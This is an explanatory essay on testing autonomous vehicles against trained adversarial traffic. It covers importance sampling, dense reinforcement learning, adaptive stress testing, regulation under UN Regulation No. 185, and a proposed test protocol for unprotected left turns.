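Testers can rarely check every sequence of actions that other drivers might take, but they can train simulated drivers to find dangerous ones. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to threaten a self-driving car at well-chosen moments, then used the results to estimate how often the car would crash in normal traffic. Other researchers use similar training to find out whether an opponent can make a car crash at all.

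### What 10,000 runs without a crash show

Suppose a tester runs a driving policy 10,000 times in randomly drawn traffic without a crash. If the policy crashes with probability $p$ per run, $n$ independent runs all end safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability falls to 5 per cent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 0.03 per cent for 10,000 runs. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the policy crashes in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 runs, as long as the traffic follows the same distribution as in the test.

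Suppose the policy always crashes when a car cuts in and brakes twice in quick succession, which happens in one run in 100,000. The test had about a 90 per cent chance of missing this. The tester's conclusion is still true, because the crash rate of 0.001 per cent is well below the limit. But a driver who knows about the double braking can cause the crash every time.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that normal traffic produces the sequence of movements $x$, and $c(x)$ the probability that the policy crashes in it. The normal crash rate and the worst case are then

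$$\sum_x P(x)\,c(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} c(x),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains the sequences that an opponent can produce. In the example, they are 0.00001 and 1. A few hostile drivers can also change the average. If one run in 100,000 includes someone who brakes twice on purpose, the crash rate doubles.

Random testing is slow even when nobody is hostile. Feng and colleagues wanted an estimate whose 90 per cent confidence interval extends at most 30 per cent to either side. This takes about 30 crashes, or

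$$n \approx \frac{(1.645/0.3)^2}{p} \approx \frac{30}{p}$$

runs. One of their simulated cars crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs of 400 metres, so random testing would need about 190 million runs.

### Making crashes common, then correcting the count

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the test and gives each one less weight in the result. Suppose that in normal traffic the car ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those runs. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. In the test, the car ahead brakes hard in half of the runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 include hard braking and 50 end in a crash. The test has made hard braking 5,000 times as common as it really is, so each crash should count as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

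$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001.$$

This is the true rate, and 1,000 random runs would probably not have produced a single crash.

In general, if the test produces the sequence $x$ with probability $q(x)$, a crash in that sequence gets the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $u_k$ is what the surrounding cars do in state $s_k$. If the test altered every car's behaviour at every step, it would multiply hundreds of these ratios, and a few runs with enormous weights could dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore leave most of the traffic alone. They alter one background vehicle at selected moments, and a neural network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

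The weighted estimate is correct on average only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every sequence that could occur in normal traffic and cause a crash, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of crash that the test never produces.

### Leaving out the uneventful moments

At most moments on a highway, nothing a nearby car does will affect whether a crash follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning still updates the network after these moments, which adds noise that obscures the useful updates. *Dense* reinforcement learning discards every moment when no available action would change the expected outcome. These moments contribute nothing to learning on average, so removing them reduces the noise without changing the training objective. In practice, the method keeps the moments when, by a cautious estimate, a crash is possible within about a second.

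To test this, the researchers trained the eight cars nearest to the ego vehicle to make it crash. Dense learning discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, including every step of 80.5 per cent of the runs. The algorithm learned to cause more crashes from the remaining steps, but made no progress when trained on all the data. In one crash, a car cut in and made the ego vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes, which led to the crash. Dense learning skips the 28 uneventful steps in between, so it can connect the two manoeuvres.

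Estimating the normal crash rate requires a different reward. Each crash reduces the network's reward, and crashes with large weights reduce it more. The network can limit this loss by producing high-weight crashes more often, which lowers their weights and makes the estimate more precise. But it can also limit the loss by avoiding those crashes, which makes the car look safer than it is. When the network learned from runs that it controlled, the resulting test did underestimate the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre with 1 per cent probability, regardless of what the network has learned.

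### From simulation to the test track

In the two-lane highway simulation, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.321 per cent of runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the estimated crash rate and the breakdown by crash type and severity matched the natural figures to within the precision of the test. The table shows how many runs each method needed for the same precision.

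| Setting | Random traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks in Michigan, the researchers used a real Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware. An augmented-reality system surrounded it with virtual cars that reacted to its movements, so the Lincoln could collide with them without damage.

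The paper claims a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the highest figures come from the track tests, which used a simplified traffic model. With the realistic model, even the accelerated test would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The simulated results, with speed-ups of roughly 1,000 to 2,400 times, are a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

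The track tests also left out perception, because the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them. The car's planner was a conventional program rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The method needs no access to the software under test, so it should work for a learned policy too.

### The most likely path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because a search that ignores it can nearly always find some failure, such as an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment. They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. A variant looks for situations where a new system fails but an older one does not, which could help a carmaker check a software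 update.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and receives the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian,} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision,} \\ -\ln(1 + M) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

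Here $d$ is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and $M$ measures how far the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors are from their expected values in the model. The search receives no penalty when pedestrians walk steadily and the sensors work perfectly, so it learns to cause a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

In two of the three scenarios, the search found a crash in which the pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both. In the other scenario, the pedestrian walked almost straight across at a normal pace, and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. This crash had a total penalty of only 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two, and was the only one that revealed something an engineer could fix.

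The paper reports that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent as many simulation steps as an older search method, but its own figures for this scenario give 43 per cent. The researchers had also multiplied the older method's average for a single run by 100, to account for the runs needed to be confident in the result.

Finding the most likely crash does not give the crash rate, which is the total probability of all crash sequences. If the most likely crash sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other crash sequences are about as likely, the crash rate is about one in a thousand.

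Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of crashes.

### Retraining the driver against its attackers

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) drops the requirement that the traffic be likely, and uses the resulting attacks to improve the driver. Its simulation has two cars on a two-lane highway, with eight possible starting arrangements. The attacker earns a large reward for a collision and smaller ones for closing in on the other car. It made a rule-based driver crash in 97 per cent of runs and a learned one in 90 per cent. These figures don't show how often the driver made a mistake, because any collision counts,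 and an attacker that started behind the other car quickly learned to speed up and hit it from the rear.

The researchers then alternated between training the attacker and retraining the learned driver. In the simplest version, each side trained only against the other's latest policy.

| Round | Crash rate with the new attacker | After retraining the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 2 | 87% | 29% |
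| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 17% |
| 5 | 77% | 20% |

The final driver crashed in 20 per cent of runs against the fifth attacker, but in 58 to 62 per cent against each of the first four, because it had lost its ability to avoid them. When each side instead trained against opponents drawn at random from all the other side's earlier policies, the driver's average crash rate against the five attackers fell from 64 to 33 per cent after four rounds, then rose to 38 per cent after the last. The researchers did not train a sixth attacker against the final driver, so its crash rate against a new opponent is unknown.

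### Testing commercial systems in 2025 and 2026

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, tried these searches on a commercial planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the car's perceived position. At a distance of 50 metres, the error along the road was typically about 2 metres.

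The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, so its crash rate in this scenario is probably below 0.15 per cent. With errors chosen by adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. These errors tended to follow one pattern and were extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so the two results are consistent.

A second method trains a diffusion model on the errors that came closest to causing a crash. It succeeded in only about 3 per cent of runs, but the failures it found were more varied and far more likely to occur. Warner and colleagues class four of its nine collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so a planner that braked earlier might have prevented some of them.

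Other recent tools try to run fewer tests on harmless situations. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses a model to predict where the system will fail and corrects the predictions as real results come in. A poor initial model slows this process. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, started from reconstructed road crashes in China and searched for variations that endanger Baidu's Apollo. The search covered 84 per cent of the safety-critical scenarios based on recorded crashes, but a self-driving car may also crash in ways that people rarely do.

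It is hard to tell how much of this testing companies do themselves. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published accounts of their safety processes, but the details of their test protocols are largely inaccessible. They propose that an independent body run two tests. The first puts the vehicle in set situations, such as a cut-in, and uses adversarial vehicles in the riskiest versions. The second estimates the crash rate in normal driving by importance sampling, as Feng and colleagues did.

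### When the traffic model is wrong

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate under the traffic model, which may not match real traffic. If real drivers brake hard three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the earlier example is three times the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct the error.

The second part of the proposal, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), compares simulated traffic with five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. However, a close match in the overall rate can hide errors that cancel out, such as too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions. The records also mostly describe people driving near other people, who may behave differently near a robotaxi that they expect to yield.

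Recordings of ordinary driving are an even poorer guide to deliberate attacks. If a manoeuvre never appears in the traffic model, $P(x) = 0$, and a crash caused by it has zero weight. The man in Denver who surrounds Waymo's cars with cones would therefore add nothing to the estimate, even if his method worked every time. Kulkarni and colleagues object that traffic based on recorded driving restricts a test to the manoeuvres in the recordings. An attacker without that restriction can find more manoeuvres, but the tester then needs another way to exclude absurd or unavoidable crashes.

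Errors in the simulator affect both kinds of test. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, for example, every lane change by a background vehicle takes one second. An ego vehicle that copes with these might fail when a real driver takes three seconds or hesitates halfway.

### When to stop searching

Random testing has a clear stopping point. To show that the crash rate is below one in a million, a tester can plan for three million runs without a crash. With importance sampling, the tester can stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, but an interval calculated from the crashes seen so far can be misleading.

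Suppose the policy in the braking example also crashes whenever a neighbouring car swerves, which happens in one normal run in 50,000. The true crash rate is then 3 in 100,000. If the trained traffic swerves in only one run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will probably include no swerve, and the estimated crash rate will stay at about 1 in 100,000. If one swerve occurs, its weight of 0.2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, seven times the true rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of runs. Such guarantees would be especially useful for test-track results based on only 117 or 156 runs.

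A search for the worst case has no comparable stopping rule, because its runs are not independent draws from normal traffic and the formula $3/n$ does not apply. A search may also fail to find crashes because of its own settings. When Warner and colleagues tuned their adaptive stress test, one learning rate produced crashes in 96 per cent of 300 runs. With the truck's software unchanged, roughly tripling that rate or cutting it to a sixth reduced the figure to 3 per cent.

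Testers can reduce this risk by using several search methods and settings, and by reserving some runs for situations that no method has singled out. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that testing only the hardest tasks may miss failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when it is unclear where the weaknesses are.

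## What a test against adversarial opponents must cover

A carmaker does not yet have to show that its driverless car can withstand an opponent trained to make it fail. The main rules at the end of 2026 require evidence about situations a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. An adversarial test would fit within these rules, but the manufacturer or the approval authority would have to choose to run one.

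### What the rules ask for

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a model that countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

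Both versions rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

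*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes the regulation's passages on testing. A manufacturer must cover "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions", choose a coverage measure and set a target for it, and use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". None of the quoted passages requires an opponent that adapts to the car. A search with trained attackers could count as an appropriate technique, but so could a fixed grid of speeds and distances.

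The rules' coverage therefore depends on how assessors read the word "foreseeable". After 30 attacks in Denver, any manufacturer can foresee that someone will box in a robotaxi with cones, but it can hardly foresee a feint that only a trained attacker has discovered, at least until somebody publishes it. If assessors read the word this way, the rules will cover known attacks and miss new ones, as KataGo's defences did.

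The EU has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The manufacturer has to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios". A paper from the French transport ministry, DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), describes the aim as covering as many reasonably foreseeable situations as possible, plus a limited number of "essential" scenarios. These are also fixed cases. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* adds that the EU scenarios mostly involve the car and one other road user. It proposes adding vehicles that hide other road users or obstruct a manoeuvre, which would bring the scenarios closer to an attack by a group.

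The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems as of March 2026, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, invited comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but according to Sidley, the country will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA also collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles. In July it began to update its voluntary guidance, and the proposed topics listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include validation with "advanced testing methodologies". Comments are open until July 2027, so the agency could still add tests against trained opponents. CBS News reports that before California lifts November's freeway ban, it wants evidence from Waymo about construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

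Industry standards treat safety and cybersecurity separately, which leaves a gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as well as foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. An oncoming driver who feints neither misuses the car nor breaks into its software, so a carmaker's safety and security teams could each assume that the other is responsible. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, and ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots. Judging by their scope, none of the four calls for testing against an opponent that learns. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for scenario-based testing, excludes misuse and cybersecurity and applies only to limited-access highways, so it would not cover a left turn in a city.

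Authorities may not need new rules to request tests against trained attackers. According to Sidley, the UN draft lets them require demonstrations or additional tests to substantiate a safety claim. If a manufacturer claims its car handles oncoming traffic at junctions, an authority could ask it to show this against trained attackers. An explicit requirement would take longer, since final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

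### The opponents at a left turn

Most of the steps in a test for an unprotected left turn can come from the studies of humanoids, Go programs, cars and robots. How to combine the steps is largely inferred, and the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the car has to cross one oncoming lane and then a pedestrian crossing on the road it is entering. The speed limit is 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour.

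| Opponent | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver | Accelerate at up to 3 m/s², brake at up to 8 m/s², pretend to yield | Leave its lane or steer at the car |
| Pedestrian | Step out, turn back, stand still | Run faster than 3 m/s or jump onto the car |
| Driver and pedestrian together | Follow a shared plan | Anything that either may not do alone |
| Bystander in a van | Wait opposite the car and hide part of the oncoming lane | Enter the car's path |

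The pair deserves a test of its own because two harmless actions can combine badly. Suppose the pedestrian steps onto the crossing just after the car sets off. The car correctly stops, but its rear is still in the oncoming lane. An oncoming driver at 15 metres per second who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

$$15 \times 1 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 34 \text{ metres}$$

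to stop. If the accomplice is closer than that, even a change of heart will not prevent the crash. Testing the driver and the pedestrian separately could miss this, as separate tests of each disturbance would have with ANYmal.

A test should run each opponent against the car under two sets of limits. Under the lawful set, the driver obeys the speed limit and the pedestrian uses the crossing as the law allows. Under the hostile set, the driver may reach 20 metres per second and the pedestrian may step out anywhere. Both sets exclude ramming, because no policy can prevent it.

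Comparing results under the two sets of limits can also reveal a failed search for attacks. Every lawful attack is also available to a hostile opponent, so the worst case under the hostile limits must be at least as bad as the worst case under the lawful ones. If attackers trained under the hostile limits do less damage, their training has failed, and the tester should run the lawful attackers under both sets of limits and report the worse result. This check would have been useful for the three-car attack, which did far less damage than the two-car attack.

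### When a collision counts as avoidable

UN Regulation No. 157 already separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones for three types of motorway event, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes. The regulation provides two models of a human driver reacting to an emergency. If a crash is preventable according to a model, the automated system should avoid it. Otherwise, the system only has to reduce the severity. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) likewise look for a calculation to replace case-by-case judgement.

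A left turn needs a driver model of its own, and a feint shows what the model has to decide. Suppose the car accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared from a standstill. Its front enters the oncoming lane after 3 metres and its rear leaves the lane after 12, so it occupies the lane from the second second to the fourth. An oncoming driver has slowed to 5 metres per second as if to yield. As the car sets off, the driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared from 30 metres away and reaches the car's path when

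$$5t + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3t^2 = 30, \qquad t \approx 3.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

They collide, and the opponent never exceeded the speed limit. But the car had time to change its mind. If it starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared after $t$ seconds, it stops after

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1.5t^2 + \frac{(1.5t)^2}{2 \times 6} \text{ metres},$$

which is less than 3 metres as long as $t$ is below about 1.8 seconds. An attentive driver could notice the acceleration and brake in that time, so the crash counts against the policy. If the opponent waits one second before accelerating, it still hits the car, but the driver now has only 0.8 seconds to react. Many careful people would crash too.

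The tester can use the driver model to judge millions of simulated crashes during training, and then have people check a sample of them in a driving simulator. Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness requires that the person act without hindsight, so the tester should mix the attacks with harmless turns to keep participants from braking every time. It would also help to choose the moment of takeover using one group of drivers and measure the result with another, because if the tester tries ten moments and reports the one at which people did best, some of their success will be due to luck.

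### Cars that get stuck, and harm to others

A proposed guidance note on Regulation No. 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats waiting at an unprotected turn as normal interaction with traffic, not as an unreasonable disruption. The test therefore should not count waiting at a left turn as a failure in itself, but it needs to distinguish a vehicle waiting for a safe gap from one that stays stopped when it could turn safely.

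One option, again an inference, is to count the safe gaps that the car refuses. A gap is safe if no permitted action by the opponent can close it before the car has cleared the lane. In the example, clearing the lane takes 4 seconds. An opponent at the speed limit covers 60 metres in that time, so if the nearest vehicle is 70 metres away and the car doesn't move, it has refused a safe gap. But under the hostile limits the opponent can cover about 76 metres, and the same refusal is justified. The tester has to say which limits apply, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any delay by assuming the worst behaviour from every other vehicle.

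An opponent that never leaves a gap can keep any driver from turning, but a human would eventually drive straight on and find another route. The test should allow the car to do the same and record how long it takes. If the car has neither turned nor driven on after three minutes, it counts as immobilised. Developers could compare the number of immobilised cases across releases without claiming that the policy was at fault in each one.

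A car may also endanger someone else while escaping the attacker, for example by braking so hard that the car behind hits it. The test should record a failure when the car's actions get a person who has no part in the attack hit, or force them to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, provided that the driver model would have avoided this. CounterPlay applies a similar rule to the driver's repeated attempts.

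A test needs separate attackers for each kind of failure, because an attacker trained on a combined reward could learn to cause only the easiest one, usually delay. The zero-sum attack on ANYmal failed in a similar way.

### How hard the attackers should try

The developer first freezes the exact release it plans to put on the road. The attackers then train from scratch against that release and may run it in simulation as often as their budget allows. One group sees only how the car moves, while another also sees the policy's internal estimate of its future reward, which helps it time its attacks. Few real attackers have either kind of access, but the test should assume that somebody may get it, because once one person discovers an attack, others can learn to use it without a computer, as happened with the ring attack in Go.

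The attacks on Go programs suggest that a reasonable budget is about 15 per cent of the computation used to train the driver. For a driver trained for 100 billion steps, that is 15 billion steps, or about 100 million attempts at the turn if each takes 150 steps.

Repeating the training from different random seeds guards against bad luck. If a training run finds a certain weakness with probability $p$, then $k$ independent runs all miss it with probability

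$$(1-p)^k.$$

If each run has a probability $p = 0.3$ of finding a weakness, five runs with different seeds will all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and ten runs about 3 per cent. But if the method cannot find the weakness at all, $p$ is zero and extra seeds do not help, so the plan also needs different methods. One might use reinforcement learning, another might recombine near misses as PlanFuzz does, and a third might look for the most likely path to a crash.

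The test trains 720 attackers, one for each combination of four opponents, two sets of limits, three kinds of failure, three methods and ten seeds. Some will look more dangerous than they are by chance. If every attacker had a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure in each run and the tester tried each one 100 times, the highest failure rate observed would probably be 7 or 8 per cent. The tester should pick the strongest attackers from one batch of runs and measure their failure rates in a new one.

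### After the developer fixes a weakness

A fix may stop one attack without making the car much safer. The tester should first run the attackers from all previous rounds against the new release, since a driving policy can lose the ability to avoid an attacker it once handled. The tester should then train new attackers against the release, some from scratch and others starting from the old attackers, because adapting an old attacker can take very little compute, as it did with KataGo.

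Ordinary driving also needs to be tested after each fix. Suppose the old release fails in 1 per cent of ordinary turns. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent, the tester needs about 7,700 turns with each release. Crashes are much rarer, so comparing crash rates would require importance sampling. The comparison should also include average speed and waiting time, because otherwise a developer could pass by making the car creep through every junction. A fix that makes the car less cautious at the junction might also make it less cautious elsewhere, so the test should include real work zones.

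The UN rules already combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). On the track, the attacker's policy should control a soft dummy car in real time. Replaying a recording of the simulated attack is not enough, because the car being tested may set off half a second later than it did in simulation, and the feint would then come too early. Virtual cars like those of Feng and colleagues would be safer and cheaper, but would not test the car's sensors.

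Finally, a test driver should try to reproduce the attack from a short written description. If the driver succeeds within a few attempts, the weakness is urgent, because a stranger could do the same. If the attack needs a computer's timing, the developer has longer to fix it. Some attacks may be that hard for people to reproduce, since few volunteers managed to topple the simulated ANYmal.

The table separates the steps that researchers or regulators have used from those that are inferences.

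| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Train attackers against a frozen policy, with several seeds | Used by Gleave and colleagues |
| Attack again after every fix | Used by Gleave, Tseng, Shi and their colleagues |
| Use a driver model to decide whether a crash was avoidable | Used in UN Regulation No. 157 for motorways; the extension to left turns is an inference |
| Have people take over without hindsight | Based on the standard of Tseng and colleagues; the procedure is an inference |
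| Count safe gaps that the car refuses | Inference |
| Compare lawful and hostile limits to check the search | Inference |
| Check ordinary performance after a fix | Used by Gleave, Tseng, Shi and their colleagues; the left-turn measures are an inference |
| Replay the attack on real hardware | Used by Shi and colleagues for ANYmal; the dummy car is an inference |
| Ask a person to copy the attack | Pelrine did this in Go; its use as a measure of urgency is an inference |

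### Publishing the search along with the result

A claim that a car "passed adversarial testing" should include the permitted motions, the attackers' access, the methods and seeds, the computation and the definition of failure. Without these details, the claim is almost useless to a regulator, because the developer could have trained one weak attacker for an hour. A developer might instead write, "After 15 billion steps each, none of 720 attackers caused an avoidable collision in more than 2 per cent of runs."

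The developer should also publish a curve showing how the best attacker improved with computation. If the curve was still rising at the end, a larger search would probably have found a stronger attack. A flat curve is more reassuring, though an attack can still improve late, as the original ring attack did.

Companies could compare such results if they tested under common conditions. Proofs about behaviour over time also lack common test conditions, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics and uncertainty. A shared simulated junction with fixed limits and budgets would be a modest start. Developers might tune their cars to that junction, so the tester would have to keep some layouts secret.

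### Objections

Cost is a serious objection to such a search. If each of 720 attackers uses 15 per cent of the computation that trained the driver, the search uses 108 times as much as the training did. At that ratio, a company that spends 10 million dollars on training would have to spend more than a billion to test a single manoeuvre, which it will not do.

The search can proceed in stages, however. If all 720 attackers first train for 0.5 per cent as many steps as the driver, and only the best 20 continue to the full 15 per cent, the total falls to about 6.6 times the driver's training. For a driver trained for 100 billion steps, this takes about 4,000 processor-hours at 46,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, the speed that Marvi and colleagues reached. At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour, this costs about 8,000 dollars. Early selection would discard an attack that improves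 late, so a few attackers chosen at random should also get the full 15 per cent.

This reply works for policies that receive a list of nearby objects. If the policy works directly from camera images, each attempt also requires generating realistic images and running a much larger network, so the search could easily take a thousand times as much computation. The tester could search against a simpler version of the policy, such as the teacher policy that some camera-based policies are trained to imitate, and then replay the best attacks against the full system. This search would miss attacks that work only on the full system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, partly because their behaviour can be hard to reproduce.

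Publishing attacks may also help people who want to carry them out. The cone trick spread by video, and copying it took no technical knowledge. Keeping every result secret would protect passengers for a while, but it would also shield developers that never fix the problem. Computer security uses a workable compromise: the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a deadline. For driving, the developer could publish the search effort and failure rates at once, give the exact movements to the approval authority, and publish the movements once a fix is deployed. Competitors also need to know, because a weakness may affect several brands. The UN working party set up a task force in September 2026 to exchange information relevant to test scenarios, and its members could perhaps share attacks in confidence.

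The compromise of a publication deadline is weakest when no fix exists. For example, a person standing at the bumper can stop nearly any cautious car, and a deadline will not produce a fix. Secrecy would also achieve little, since anyone can discover this attack by standing in front of a car.

The other common objection is that trained opponents do things no real person would do, so developers will waste effort on imaginary crashes and make their cars worse at ordinary driving. This is true of many published attacks, including those that reward ramming. The motion limits, the driver model and the attempt by a human test driver are meant to remove such cases, and the check on ordinary driving shows whether a fix does more harm than good. Developers can also rank the remaining attacks by their likelihood in normal traffic and start with those that a distracted or impatient driver might produce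 by accident.

An attack that looks artificial may still reveal a real problem. Training against learned attackers helped the real ANYmal and G1 robots on difficult ground. There is less evidence for cars, but a car that crashes because it assumes a slowing vehicle will yield may also crash when an ordinary driver slows to read a street sign and then speeds up.
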